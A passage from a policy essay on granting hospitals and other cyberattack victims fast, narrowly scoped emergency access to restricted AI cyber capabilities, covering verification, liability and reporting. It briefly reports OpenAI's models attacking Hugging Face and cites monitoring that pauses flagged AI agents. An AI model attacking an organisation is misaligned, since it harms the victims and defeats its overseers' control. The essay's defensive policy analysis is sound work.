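| After-the-fact review | Signed statement within seven days, final report within 15 working days | Public report within 30 days of the end, based partly on a random sample of users |

The exact periods are judgement calls. An initial 72 hours covers a weekend, and one renewal brings the total to six days, which is longer than the intruder was active at Hugging Face. The seven-day statement is based on the rule for telephone prescriptions, and the 15 working days are based on the FDA's deadline for paperwork after an emergency request.

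Expiry stops a company from leaving access open by accident. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, study the related problem of giving outside testers secure access to AI models. They list "credential compromise" and "access persistence" among seven security risks. A grant that someone must renew reduces both, because a stolen login is useful for only a few days.

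The quickest way to build the single-incident route would be to temporarily give victims the settings of an existing lower tier, such as Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. If an organisation applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic already grants it the lower tier while reviewing the rest of the application. An emergency grant would add an earlier stage to this process.

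The company should test these settings on evidence from old incidents before it promises anything to a hospital, because the model's trained refusals could still block a responder. Neither route should take away help that an ordinary account already provides, since that was the mistake the US made with coronavirus tests.

### How to check a stranger at night

The quickest check is for the responder to prove control of the hospital's internet domain or cloud account. For the domain, the company sends the responder a random code to add to the domain's public records. For the cloud account, the responder runs a command that only an administrator could run. Anthropic already uses such a command when applicants link a cloud account. Either check would stop an impostor who knows only the hospital's name and address, but not an intruder who has an administrator's password.

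The phone call is meant to catch that intruder. The reviewer takes the number from a source older than the attack, such as the company's account records, a sponsor's directory or a health regulator's register, and never from the request. A manager's mobile is better than the hospital switchboard, because hospital phones often run over the same network the intruder has entered. The reviewer should speak to someone other than the responder, so that one stolen identity isn't enough to gain access. If that person doesn't know about the request, the call also alerts the hospital that somebody is impersonating it.

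A sponsor is an organisation that knows the victim and can confirm that the victim has reported an attack and that the responder works for the victim. A national response team such as Ukraine's CERT-UA could do this. MS-ISAC is a natural candidate for US public hospitals, since it already supports them and works with OpenAI. Neither is known to have taken on this role, and a sponsor would need staff who answer at night. Criminals would also try to impersonate sponsors, as they did with the police, so the reviewer should phone the sponsor too.

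| Who is asking | Proof of control | Call to a known contact | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider posing as a hospital | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Intruder inside the hospital's network | Passes | Usually stops | May stop |
| Gang that has infected its own server | Passes | Passes if it set up a front company early | Usually stops |
| Dishonest employee of a real victim | Passes | May pass | May pass |

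None of these checks reliably stops the dishonest employee. The main protections there are the narrow scope and the log.

A small clinic may have no sponsor and no phone number that the company can trust. It could still use a more limited service, uploading a suspicious file or log and receiving a fixed-format report covering what the program does, which addresses it contacts, which accounts it accessed and how to remove it. The clinic could not chat with the model or steer it. Anthropic's programme already has a category for this kind of tool, the "constrained product", whose users also can't see the model's raw output. A criminal could upload new malware to find out what defenders would notice, but malware-scanning websites already offer a similar test.

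### Why analysis opens first

Under the illustrative figures for false requests, an AI company needs to be only about 80% sure that an applicant is genuine before opening access to analysis, but 98% sure before opening access to everything. For a hospital with a known contact, the company might reach 80% with two phone calls, but reaching 98% in the middle of the night would be much harder.

Responders also need analysis from the start, but they usually don't need an exploit until the end. By then the hospital has had days to get ordinary approval or find a firm that has it.

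Mistakenly helping an impostor is also easier to limit when the help is analysis, because the company can cut off the rest once it discovers the impostor, whereas it can't take back an exploit it has already provided.

The line between analysis and attack is blurred, though. Explaining why a command failed can help an attacker fix it, and listing the traces a program leaves tells its author what to hide. A workable rule is that the model may describe what an attacker's commands and programs did and how to detect, contain or remove them, but may not repair, improve or adapt them. This rule will sometimes block honest work, such as restoring damaged malware to see what it was for, but a reviewer could allow such requests individually.

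Testing a repair with an exploit that the responders found in their own logs is an intermediate case. The attacker already has that exploit, so helping the hospital run it against an isolated copy of the repaired system adds little danger. The company could allow this testing after a day, once a second reviewer has looked at the log.

Emergency access should never allow users to create new exploits. If a hospital needs one to test a repair, an approved testing firm or the AI company could write it, run it and tell the hospital only whether the repair stopped it. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a similar arrangement for extremely capable models, in which the owner keeps the model to itself and runs attack tests for other organisations. Outside testing is slower than letting the hospital run its own test, so hospitals should know in advance whom to call.

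### The hospital at two o'clock on Saturday

In this example, a hospital has no approval from any AI company. In the spring, it spent ten minutes registering a director's mobile number with the national response team, which has agreed to act as a sponsor. The times below are targets that seem achievable, not measurements.

| Time | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:00 | Staff find ransom notes on several computers. The head of IT disconnects them and phones the national response team | None, because containment doesn't wait for AI access |
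| 02:20 | An ordinary model refuses to take the ransomware apart. The head of IT requests emergency access from a clean laptop, over a personal phone's connection | The request names a person, the affected systems and the blocked task |
| 02:25 | The fixed-format analysis service opens | Automatic limits on the type and number of files |
| 02:30 | The head of IT adds the code to the hospital's domain records | The requester controls the domain |
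| 02:40 | A reviewer calls the director's mobile, using the number on the sponsor's list | A second person confirms the request and the responder's name |
| 02:50 | The reviewer calls the national response team | The hospital has reported an attack |
| 03:05 | The reviewer grants 72 hours of analysis to the head of IT | The scope matches the blocked task |
| 03:20 | The new settings take effect | A test request gets a useful answer |
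| 04:30 | The analysis suggests that the intruder used a supplier's remote login. The hospital disables it | The head of IT finds the login in the original logs |
| 11:00 | A hired response firm joins, and the hospital files an ordinary application for access | The reviewer calls the firm on a known number, and the director confirms that the hospital hired it |
| Sunday 15:00 | An analyst asks for a new exploit to test a repair, and the safeguards block it | The reviewer passes the job to an approved testing firm |
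| Monday 15:00 | The reviewer extends the grant until early Friday | The director confirms the need, and the reviewer reads a sample of the log |
| Tuesday 18:00 | Ordinary approval arrives, and the emergency grant ends | The company closes the workspace and cancels its credentials |
| The next Saturday | The hospital sends a signed statement | The statement matches what the head of IT and the director said on the night |
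| Friday, 20 days after the attack | The hospital sends its final report | Someone who did not approve the grant compares the report with the log |

The hospital gets analysis access an hour after asking. Under Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access, it would have waited until early Monday at best, about 47 hours longer. The faster access may not save the files that the ransomware had already encrypted by 03:20, but it could help the hospital find out whether the intruder has another way in, which it must know before restoring anything from backups.

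The call at 02:40 is the weakest step. If the director is asleep, the reviewer should try two more registered contacts. The hospital has only the fixed-format service until one of them answers. A hospital can reduce this risk by registering several people and holding a drill. Cyber Security News points out that most organisations have never tested what they would do if their AI tool refused to help during an incident.

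The final report should cover what the responder used the model for, whether it helped, and whether anyone tried something outside the scope. The company could use it to learn which requests its ordinary safeguards should have allowed. If the report doesn't match the log, or the hospital never sends a report, the company should investigate and refuse further emergency requests until it has an explanation. Serious cases could go to an outside body. Lawfare has published a proposal for an independent US board to investigate the role of AI in real cyberattacks.

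### Compromised email, hired firms and confidential evidence

The procedure has to work without the victim's email, since the intruder may be reading it. The responder should open a new account on a clean device, and the AI company should deliver its decision by phone and on the request page. Anthropic currently emails its decisions and asks organisations to apply from an account on their own email domain where they have one, so it would have to make exceptions to both practices. It could still verify the responder's identity, because it already asks individual applicants for photo identification and sometimes a live selfie.

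OpenAI's requirement for a physical security key would also need an exception. A passkey on a clean phone should be good enough for 72 hours of analysis. The company should never add emergency access to the hospital's existing account, and it should offer to freeze that account in case the intruder has its keys. This separation is easier on Anthropic's developer platform, where an administrator can assign access to one workspace and choose its members, than on its Team plan, where access applies to every user.

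A hired firm should apply in its own name and use its own staff and devices. The grant would cover one firm, one client and one incident, and would end if either the firm or the client withdrew. This would be an exception to the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI place on work for clients. To keep firms from using emergency grants in place of ordinary approval, the AI company could give each firm one emergency grant and then expect an ordinary application before the next. But, like the FDA, it should not refuse a second emergency grant only because that application is unfinished.

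Confidential evidence is harder to handle. The request for emergency access need not contain any, because the blocked request's number is enough to identify what the safeguards blocked. OpenAI already tells users who report a wrongly blocked request not to send secrets, private keys or confidential third-party data unless it asks for them. For the analysis, responders can leave out patient files, which rarely help to explain how malware works, and replace any passwords in the logs, though they can't always know what a log contains before analysing it.

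The company needs a record to catch impostors. It could delete the material when the review closes, unless it suspects misuse, and never train models on it. Staff would read it only after an alert or as part of the review. Anthropic is preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that will let eligible organisations store such data in cloud infrastructure they control. This would suit only hospitals that had set it up before the emergency.

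*Asymmetry by Design* also suggests using secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that isolate sensitive data from the rest of the machine. It warns that AI companies have a commercial incentive to compete by offering less monitoring, which is a reason for them to agree on a minimum level of monitoring. Even with these protections, a hospital may need a contract before it can lawfully send patient data to an AI company. The company should publish a standard contract that hospitals can sign in advance.

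### When no reviewer answers

OpenAI's rule for a different kind of emergency defaults to the safer option if staff are still uncertain when time runs out. When its monitoring flags one of its own AI agents for apparently dangerous behaviour, staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

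An emergency request that nobody answers should never give the requester access to more than the fixed-format service. If unanswered requests were approved automatically, a gang could gain access by sending more requests than the reviewers could handle. The company should instead alert a second reviewer after ten minutes and a manager after 30, and publish how often requests go unanswered. If there is still no answer, it should tell the victim plainly, so that the responders can turn to an open-weight model or an approved firm instead of waiting.

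A sudden surge of requests would overwhelm even a well-staffed review team. Suppose four people are on duty and each request takes one of them 30 minutes. They can handle eight an hour, so 1,000 requests would take 125 hours, or more than five days. Putting hospitals with an active intruder ahead of companies that only fear one would help a little. But if most of the requests concern the same flaw, the company would be checking the same emergency hundreds of times. It should switch to the declared route before the queue becomes unmanageable. Gilead tried a similar switch for remdesivir, from individual requests to group programmes, but only after its queue had reached that point.

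### Testing the declared route on PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. The flaws let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects the accounts that security companies and developers published at the time. The maintainers had planned to keep the details secret until 14:00 UTC, but word leaked. Amazon found attack code circulating from about 02:00 that day, and one of its decoy servers had recorded an attempt on 17 October. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

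The first realistic moment for a declaration was about 02:00 on 21 October, when there was attack code but no fix. The attempt four days earlier was a single attack on a decoy, and Amazon reported it only after the fixes came out. Describing the flaws in detail could have given attackers clues, so before 14:00 the declaration should have named only PHP and the kinds of help on offer.

That help would have achieved little in the first 12 hours. An AI model could have shown site owners how to find their PHP servers, save their logs and apply stopgaps. But an ordinary account is enough for most of these tasks, and Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP developer, warned that the only real remedy was to install the fixed version. Some owners took their sites offline, which required no AI.

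The declared route would have been more useful after 14:00. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that widespread attacks began soon after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Owners then needed to know whether someone had already broken in. To answer that, a model has to read captured attack code, examine suspicious files and write rules for detecting further attempts, and safeguards may interrupt this work. But nobody seems to have reported that AI refusals hampered the response to PHP2Shell, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

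Requiring membership of the class would have screened out almost nobody, because anyone, including a criminal, can set up a PHP website. Every task on the list therefore had to be safe in an attacker's hands. Requiring proof of control would mainly have stopped people from using the grant to examine other people's servers. A declaration for a small, known group, such as one country's water utilities, could safely allow more because the company could check each applicant against a list of members.

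PHP2Shell also shows why a declaration shouldn't unlock exploit creation. About a week after the fixes, the security company Wiz had found no public exploit that worked against arbitrary targets, although some of its partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against a variety of targets. If every site owner could have asked a strong model for a working exploit "to test my server", the model might have given attackers the exploit they lacked. Owners could check their servers more safely by comparing their version number with the maintainers' list of fixed versions.

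Weekly expiry would have worked fairly well. A declaration made on 21 October would have come up for renewal on the 28th, and by then there were two good reasons to renew it. An attack had succeeded on a researcher's honeypot, and Fadilpašić (2026) had reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* a further flaw that would not get an emergency patch.

The next decision was due on 4 November. That day, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported attacks that chained PHP2Shell with another exploit, so the company could have renewed the declaration again. Without further evidence, it would have lapsed on 11 November. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw. The new flaw would have needed a new finding, because stopgaps and detection rules for the old flaws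 might not have worked on it. The company could have reused most of the earlier text and published the finding within hours.

Ferreira also reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. An emergency route would not have helped during those years, when the maintainers could have fixed the bug before attackers knew of it.

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. There is some reason to think so. According to one explanation Tsai cites, an attack must repeatedly reach the same slot on a server, which is easy on a test machine but difficult on a busy website, where other visitors' requests keep changing the order. But the security company Dream found signs of a campaign that had taken complete control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell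 with a second exploit.

An AI company deciding at 02:00 on 21 October could not have known which account was more accurate. Allowing only analysis would have wasted some computing time and staff attention if the alarm was false, whereas allowing exploit creation could have made the attacks worse even if the alarm was justified.

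## Who should decide, keep watch and bear liability?

For a single attack, the AI company should decide whether to grant access, and a sponsor outside the company should confirm who the victim is. A government is better suited to declaring a widespread emergency than to approving access for one hospital at a time. In the United States, nobody has clear legal power to make a company grant access. State laws on AI incidents would probably not require a company to report that an attacker had misused an emergency grant, so the public would depend on what the company chose to publish.

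### Three possible deciders

| | Company alone | Company with a sponsor | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, if staff are on duty | One more phone call, if the sponsor answers | Hours with a night desk, weeks if it studies each case in depth |
| Knowledge | The model and the account's history | Also the victim and its responders | Threats and other victims, but less about everyday use of the model |
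| Conflict of interest | Fear of lawsuits, commercial ties, possibly a role in the attack | The victim may be paying the sponsor | Espionage, politics, disputes with AI companies |
| Reach | Wherever the company offers its programme | Wherever it has a sponsor it trusts | Its own country and any allies it agrees to help |

Anthropic says applications for the highest tier of its programme take longest because it reviews every organisation in depth with the US government. The government's involvement may not be what causes the delay, since this tier also covers the most dangerous work. The FDA answers emergency drug requests within hours, so a government can be quick if it sets up an office for that purpose, but no such office exists for AI.

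The company knows most about what its model could do in the wrong hands, but it may never have heard of the hospital. A national response team or a sector body is more likely to know the hospital, and a government may know that the same gang attacked three other hospitals that week. The decision requires all of this information, but only the company can change the model's settings, so it makes sense for the others to advise and the company to decide.

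The company's conflict of interest can be serious. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI decided whether Hugging Face could join its vetted-access programme. It agreed, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked it for its collaboration. If it had refused, Hugging Face would have had nowhere to appeal. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, but it didn't announce any outside review of its decision on access.

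Approval could also have caused a problem, because AI companies monitor approved users. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models to investigate the attack, OpenAI could have held a record of the victim's investigation into OpenAI. A company whose own model may be involved should therefore hand the decision and the log to somebody else. The simplest solution would be for a rival AI company to provide access and for the sponsor to pass on its checks, so that the victim doesn't have to start again.

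Sponsors have conflicts of interest too. A response firm earns money from the client it vouches for, so its endorsement should count for less than a national team's. Somebody has to decide which sponsors to trust. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for advanced AI. Lawfare compared it to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body could accredit sponsors, but Lawfare noted that allies may be reluctant to treat an American, industry-funded body as an international authority. National response teams already work together, so they could more easily vouch for each other.

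### Governments as gatekeepers

In 2026, the US government began to influence who could use the strongest models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Any responder relying on either model, American or foreign, would have lost it overnight, however good their credentials.

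Fable was available again by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried to use it. But the episode is a strong argument against letting Washington alone decide. It also shows a limit of the sponsor system, since a French sponsor can't overrule an American export order. The US government could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that foreign hospitals may keep narrow, defensive access during an attack.

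Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had told the government who the partners were, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later. That may be a reasonable time to review a new model, but a hospital responding to a cyberattack could not wait that long for access.

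The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. But it objects to secret decisions by a president with a record of punishing opponents, and it wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies go to court. The center is a political opponent of the administration, but the more right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation has made a similar complaint. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the new arrangements as a licensing system that companies could not really refuse.

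A government could still declare a wide emergency, as the US health secretary does for medical products. It has information from intelligence agencies and many victims, and it would make one public decision about a flaw rather than hundreds of private decisions about organisations. AI companies should be free to declare an emergency and open access themselves if the government is slow, and to refuse access if they think the help would be dangerous.

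OpenAI's Fouad Matin said in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Any emergency route involves some picking, because somebody has to refuse requests. Published criteria and an outside sponsor would at least make it harder to favour large customers.

### Can anyone force a company to help?

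The FDA can't order a manufacturer to supply an unapproved drug, and patients have failed to establish a constitutional right to such drugs. A patient group, the Abigail Alliance, sued the FDA to let terminally ill patients buy unapproved drugs that had passed the first stage of human testing. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the group 2–1 in 2006. The full court reversed that decision in 2007, in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, and held that the Constitution protects no such right. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

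A hospital that wanted to force an AI company to help would have an even weaker constitutional argument than the Abigail Alliance, which asked the government to stop forbidding a sale between a willing company and patient. The hospital would be asking a court to make an unwilling company sell, and the Constitution mainly restrains governments, not private businesses.

The government's best-known tool for compelling a company is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require businesses to put national defence orders ahead of other work. The law defines national defence to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so an order on behalf of hospitals is conceivable.

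In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use this law against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that whether the government could use the law this way depended on exactly what it was demanding, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. Lawfare reported that the administration then apparently dropped the threat and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. The dispute did not settle whether the law could force an AI company to change its safeguards.

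Rozenshtein's distinction would probably matter a great deal for emergency access. An order to move a hospital to the front of the queue for Anthropic's Defense Access would resemble an ordinary priority order, because Anthropic already offers that service. An order to remove safeguards that Anthropic keeps for every customer would be closer to making the company build a new product, and a court might well reject the order.

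President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the federal policy closest to emergency access. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance that, among other things, would make cybersecurity tools, including the most advanced models "where appropriate", easier to get for state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which is a good list of the organisations most likely to need help. But the order doesn't mention access during an attack, creates no mandatory licensing and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

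The order also set up a voluntary scheme under which AI companies and the government choose "trusted partners" to get new models early. It is hard to tell whether responders would benefit, because the administration kept the list of partners and the thresholds secret, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The administration had still not published the scheme in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the scheme might prevent companies from sharing models with other governments.

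A contract is a more practical way to get an enforceable promise. A hospital group, or a government buying on behalf of hospitals, could pay an AI company to answer emergency calls within an hour and to compensate the buyer if it doesn't. The company could still refuse a suspicious request. Forcing the company to grant access would be much harder to justify, because it would take the final decision away from the organisation that best understands the model's dangers.

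### Should the law protect companies that help?

American law doesn't generally require a business to rescue a stranger, so an AI company has more reason to fear a lawsuit for helping an attacker than for refusing to help a real hospital.

Congress dealt with a similar fear among drug companies in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) of 2005. When the health secretary issues a declaration, the law protects people who make, distribute, prescribe or give the listed products from most lawsuits over resulting injuries. The main exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the person suing must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence. Anyone seriously injured by a product can instead apply to a federal compensation fund, normally within a year of receiving the product. The fund doesn't pay for pain and suffering, and it has compensated only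 a tiny share of the people who applied over COVID-19 products.

An AI version of this liability protection could encourage companies to answer quickly. It might matter even more to sponsors. A national response team or an industry body gains little by confirming a hospital's identity at three in the morning, and would be foolish to do so if an honest mistake could bankrupt it.

But immunity would take the right to sue from victims who, unlike people injured by an emergency vaccine, had never hoped to benefit from the product. One example is a school attacked by a gang that was mistakenly given emergency access to AI. The PREP Act also usually protects products that the FDA has approved or authorised, whereas no comparable agency checks emergency access to AI. Full immunity would remove one of the few financial reasons for a company to make the phone calls properly.

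The formula for deciding how sure a company must be helps to show what a sensible compromise would look like. If the harm of helping an attacker is 4 times *B*, the benefit of helping a real victim, the company ought to approve a request when *p*, the chance that it is genuine, is above 80%. But suppose the company itself gains only 5% of *B*, through fees and goodwill, and would have to pay for all of the harm. On purely financial grounds, it would approve only if:

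*p* × 0.05*B* > (1 − *p*) × 4*B*

This requires *p* to be above 98.8%, so the company would refuse many requests it should approve. With full immunity, it would pay nothing for a mistake and have a financial reason to approve almost anyone. If it paid for 5% of the harm, the same as its share of the benefit, the threshold would return to 80%.

Real companies also care about their reputations, and suing one would be difficult because the victim would have to prove that the grant made the attack possible. The 5% is only an illustration, but the calculation supports a partial shield over either extreme. The law could cap a company's liability if it had called a known contact, kept to the narrow scope, preserved the log and completed the review. The company should lose that protection for gross negligence, such as skipping the call, as well as for wilful misconduct. A fund that AI companies pay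 into could cover the school's losses above the cap.

Sponsors and responders who act in good faith could have fuller protection, because they have less control over the model. If the government ordered a company to grant access, the government should take on the liability. The Defense Production Act already protects companies from damages for acts that result from complying with orders issued under it.

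### When access disappears

In August 2026, some users of OpenAI's programme found they could do little when the company withdrew their access. On 19 August, several people reported on OpenAI's community forum that they had lost Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier, without warning. One had received access only the day before. Another could no longer open old conversations in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, according to the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. An incident responder who lost access this way could also lose earlier analysis stored in those conversations.

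OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify their identity again. Its help page said that OpenAI had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and it apologised. The fault may have let in people who did not qualify, which would be a good reason to recheck the affected users, but it was harder to justify removing their access without warning.

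Reapplying did not always help. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had held access for more than a month describes following OpenAI's instructions and being found ineligible. Support staff confirmed that a technical issue had caused the original loss, but said they couldn't restore the old approval or change the new result. Others reported that three failed attempts locked them out of the process. At the time, OpenAI allowed no appeals. By late November it was letting some people try again, but support staff still couldn't explain which checks an applicant had failed.

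These are complaints from people who chose to post, so they don't show how many users lost access or how many got it back. None of the posters reported being in the middle of an attack. But a fault like this could easily cut off a responder during one, and so could Anthropic's ordinary limits on user numbers. If an organisation exceeds the limit for either of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit, so a response firm that added staff for a large incident could lock out its whole team.

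A fair system for emergency grants would need the following:

- **Warning.** If the problem is administrative, the company should phone the responder and leave access on while it rechecks. If it suspects an attacker, it should cut access first and phone the victim's known contact immediately afterwards.
- **A reason.** The company could tell the user whether the problem was identity, account security, forbidden work or its own mistake. It need not reveal the exact check, which would help impostors.
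- **A person who can reverse the decision.** This should be someone who did not make it, available day and night, with a target of an hour during an attack. The sponsor could supply fresh evidence.
- **Access to earlier work.** Unless the company suspects misuse, the responder should be able to download the analysis already done.

An appeal also gives impostors another chance to persuade somebody, so the company should require new evidence and not just a more urgent story.

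### Would a company have to report misuse?

If a gang obtained an emergency grant, used it to improve its malware and shut down a hospital for a week, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would probably not require the AI company to report it. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. An attack that the gang directed itself would fall outside that definition, however much damage it did.

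New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It largely follows California's approach, so it probably leaves the same gap. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might look at emergency grants, but is more likely to if the developer's published safety framework includes them.

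An AI company could therefore make its emergency route easier to enforce by writing it into that framework, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published rules. A promise to review every grant within 15 working days would then have some legal weight, even though the misuse itself might not be reportable. However, a company may prefer to promise less to reduce the risk of a fine.

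Congress has not set rules for reporting AI incidents, and the administration's unpublished scheme has no process for reporting them publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios also notes that the state laws did not capture what happened at Hugging Face. The European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The week-long hospital shutdown might qualify, depending on how lasting the damage was and whether anyone could link it to the model.

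That link is a problem for any reporting law, because the hospital may never learn that its attacker had used an emergency grant, and the AI company may never learn about the hospital. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, has called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate serious incidents. For emergency access, an investigator would need to be able to compare the company's logs with evidence from victims. The company should have to report once it has good reason to think a grant went to an impostor, even without proof of harm.

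### What companies should publish

An AI company could publish the figures below every six months without waiting for a law. If it received only a few requests, it could combine reporting periods or leave out details that might identify a victim.

| Measure | What to count | What the figure alone could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | All requests, by type of applicant and region | Victims who gave up before applying |
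| Median time to decision | Time from the request to the decision, plus the time until access works | Very long waits at night or at weekends |
| Refusals | Number and reason, and how many applicants later proved genuine | Approvals so narrow that they were useless |
| Misuse found | Confirmed and suspected cases, and how many grants somebody checked | Misuse that nobody looked for |
| Reviews completed | Share finished on time, and share done by an outsider | Reviews that only confirmed the paperwork |

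The median response time is not enough on its own because it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. If an AI company answers six requests in 20 minutes each and four in ten hours each, its median is still 20 minutes. Publishing the time within which it answered 90% of requests would reveal the long delays.

Misuse is the hardest to measure, and a company that looks for it can miss it. If 3% of all grants went to attackers, a random sample of 100 grants would have about a 5% chance of including none of those.

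Sponsors should publish their own totals. If a national response team vouched for 40 victims and the AI company reported only 25 requests from them, somebody would know to ask about the other 15.
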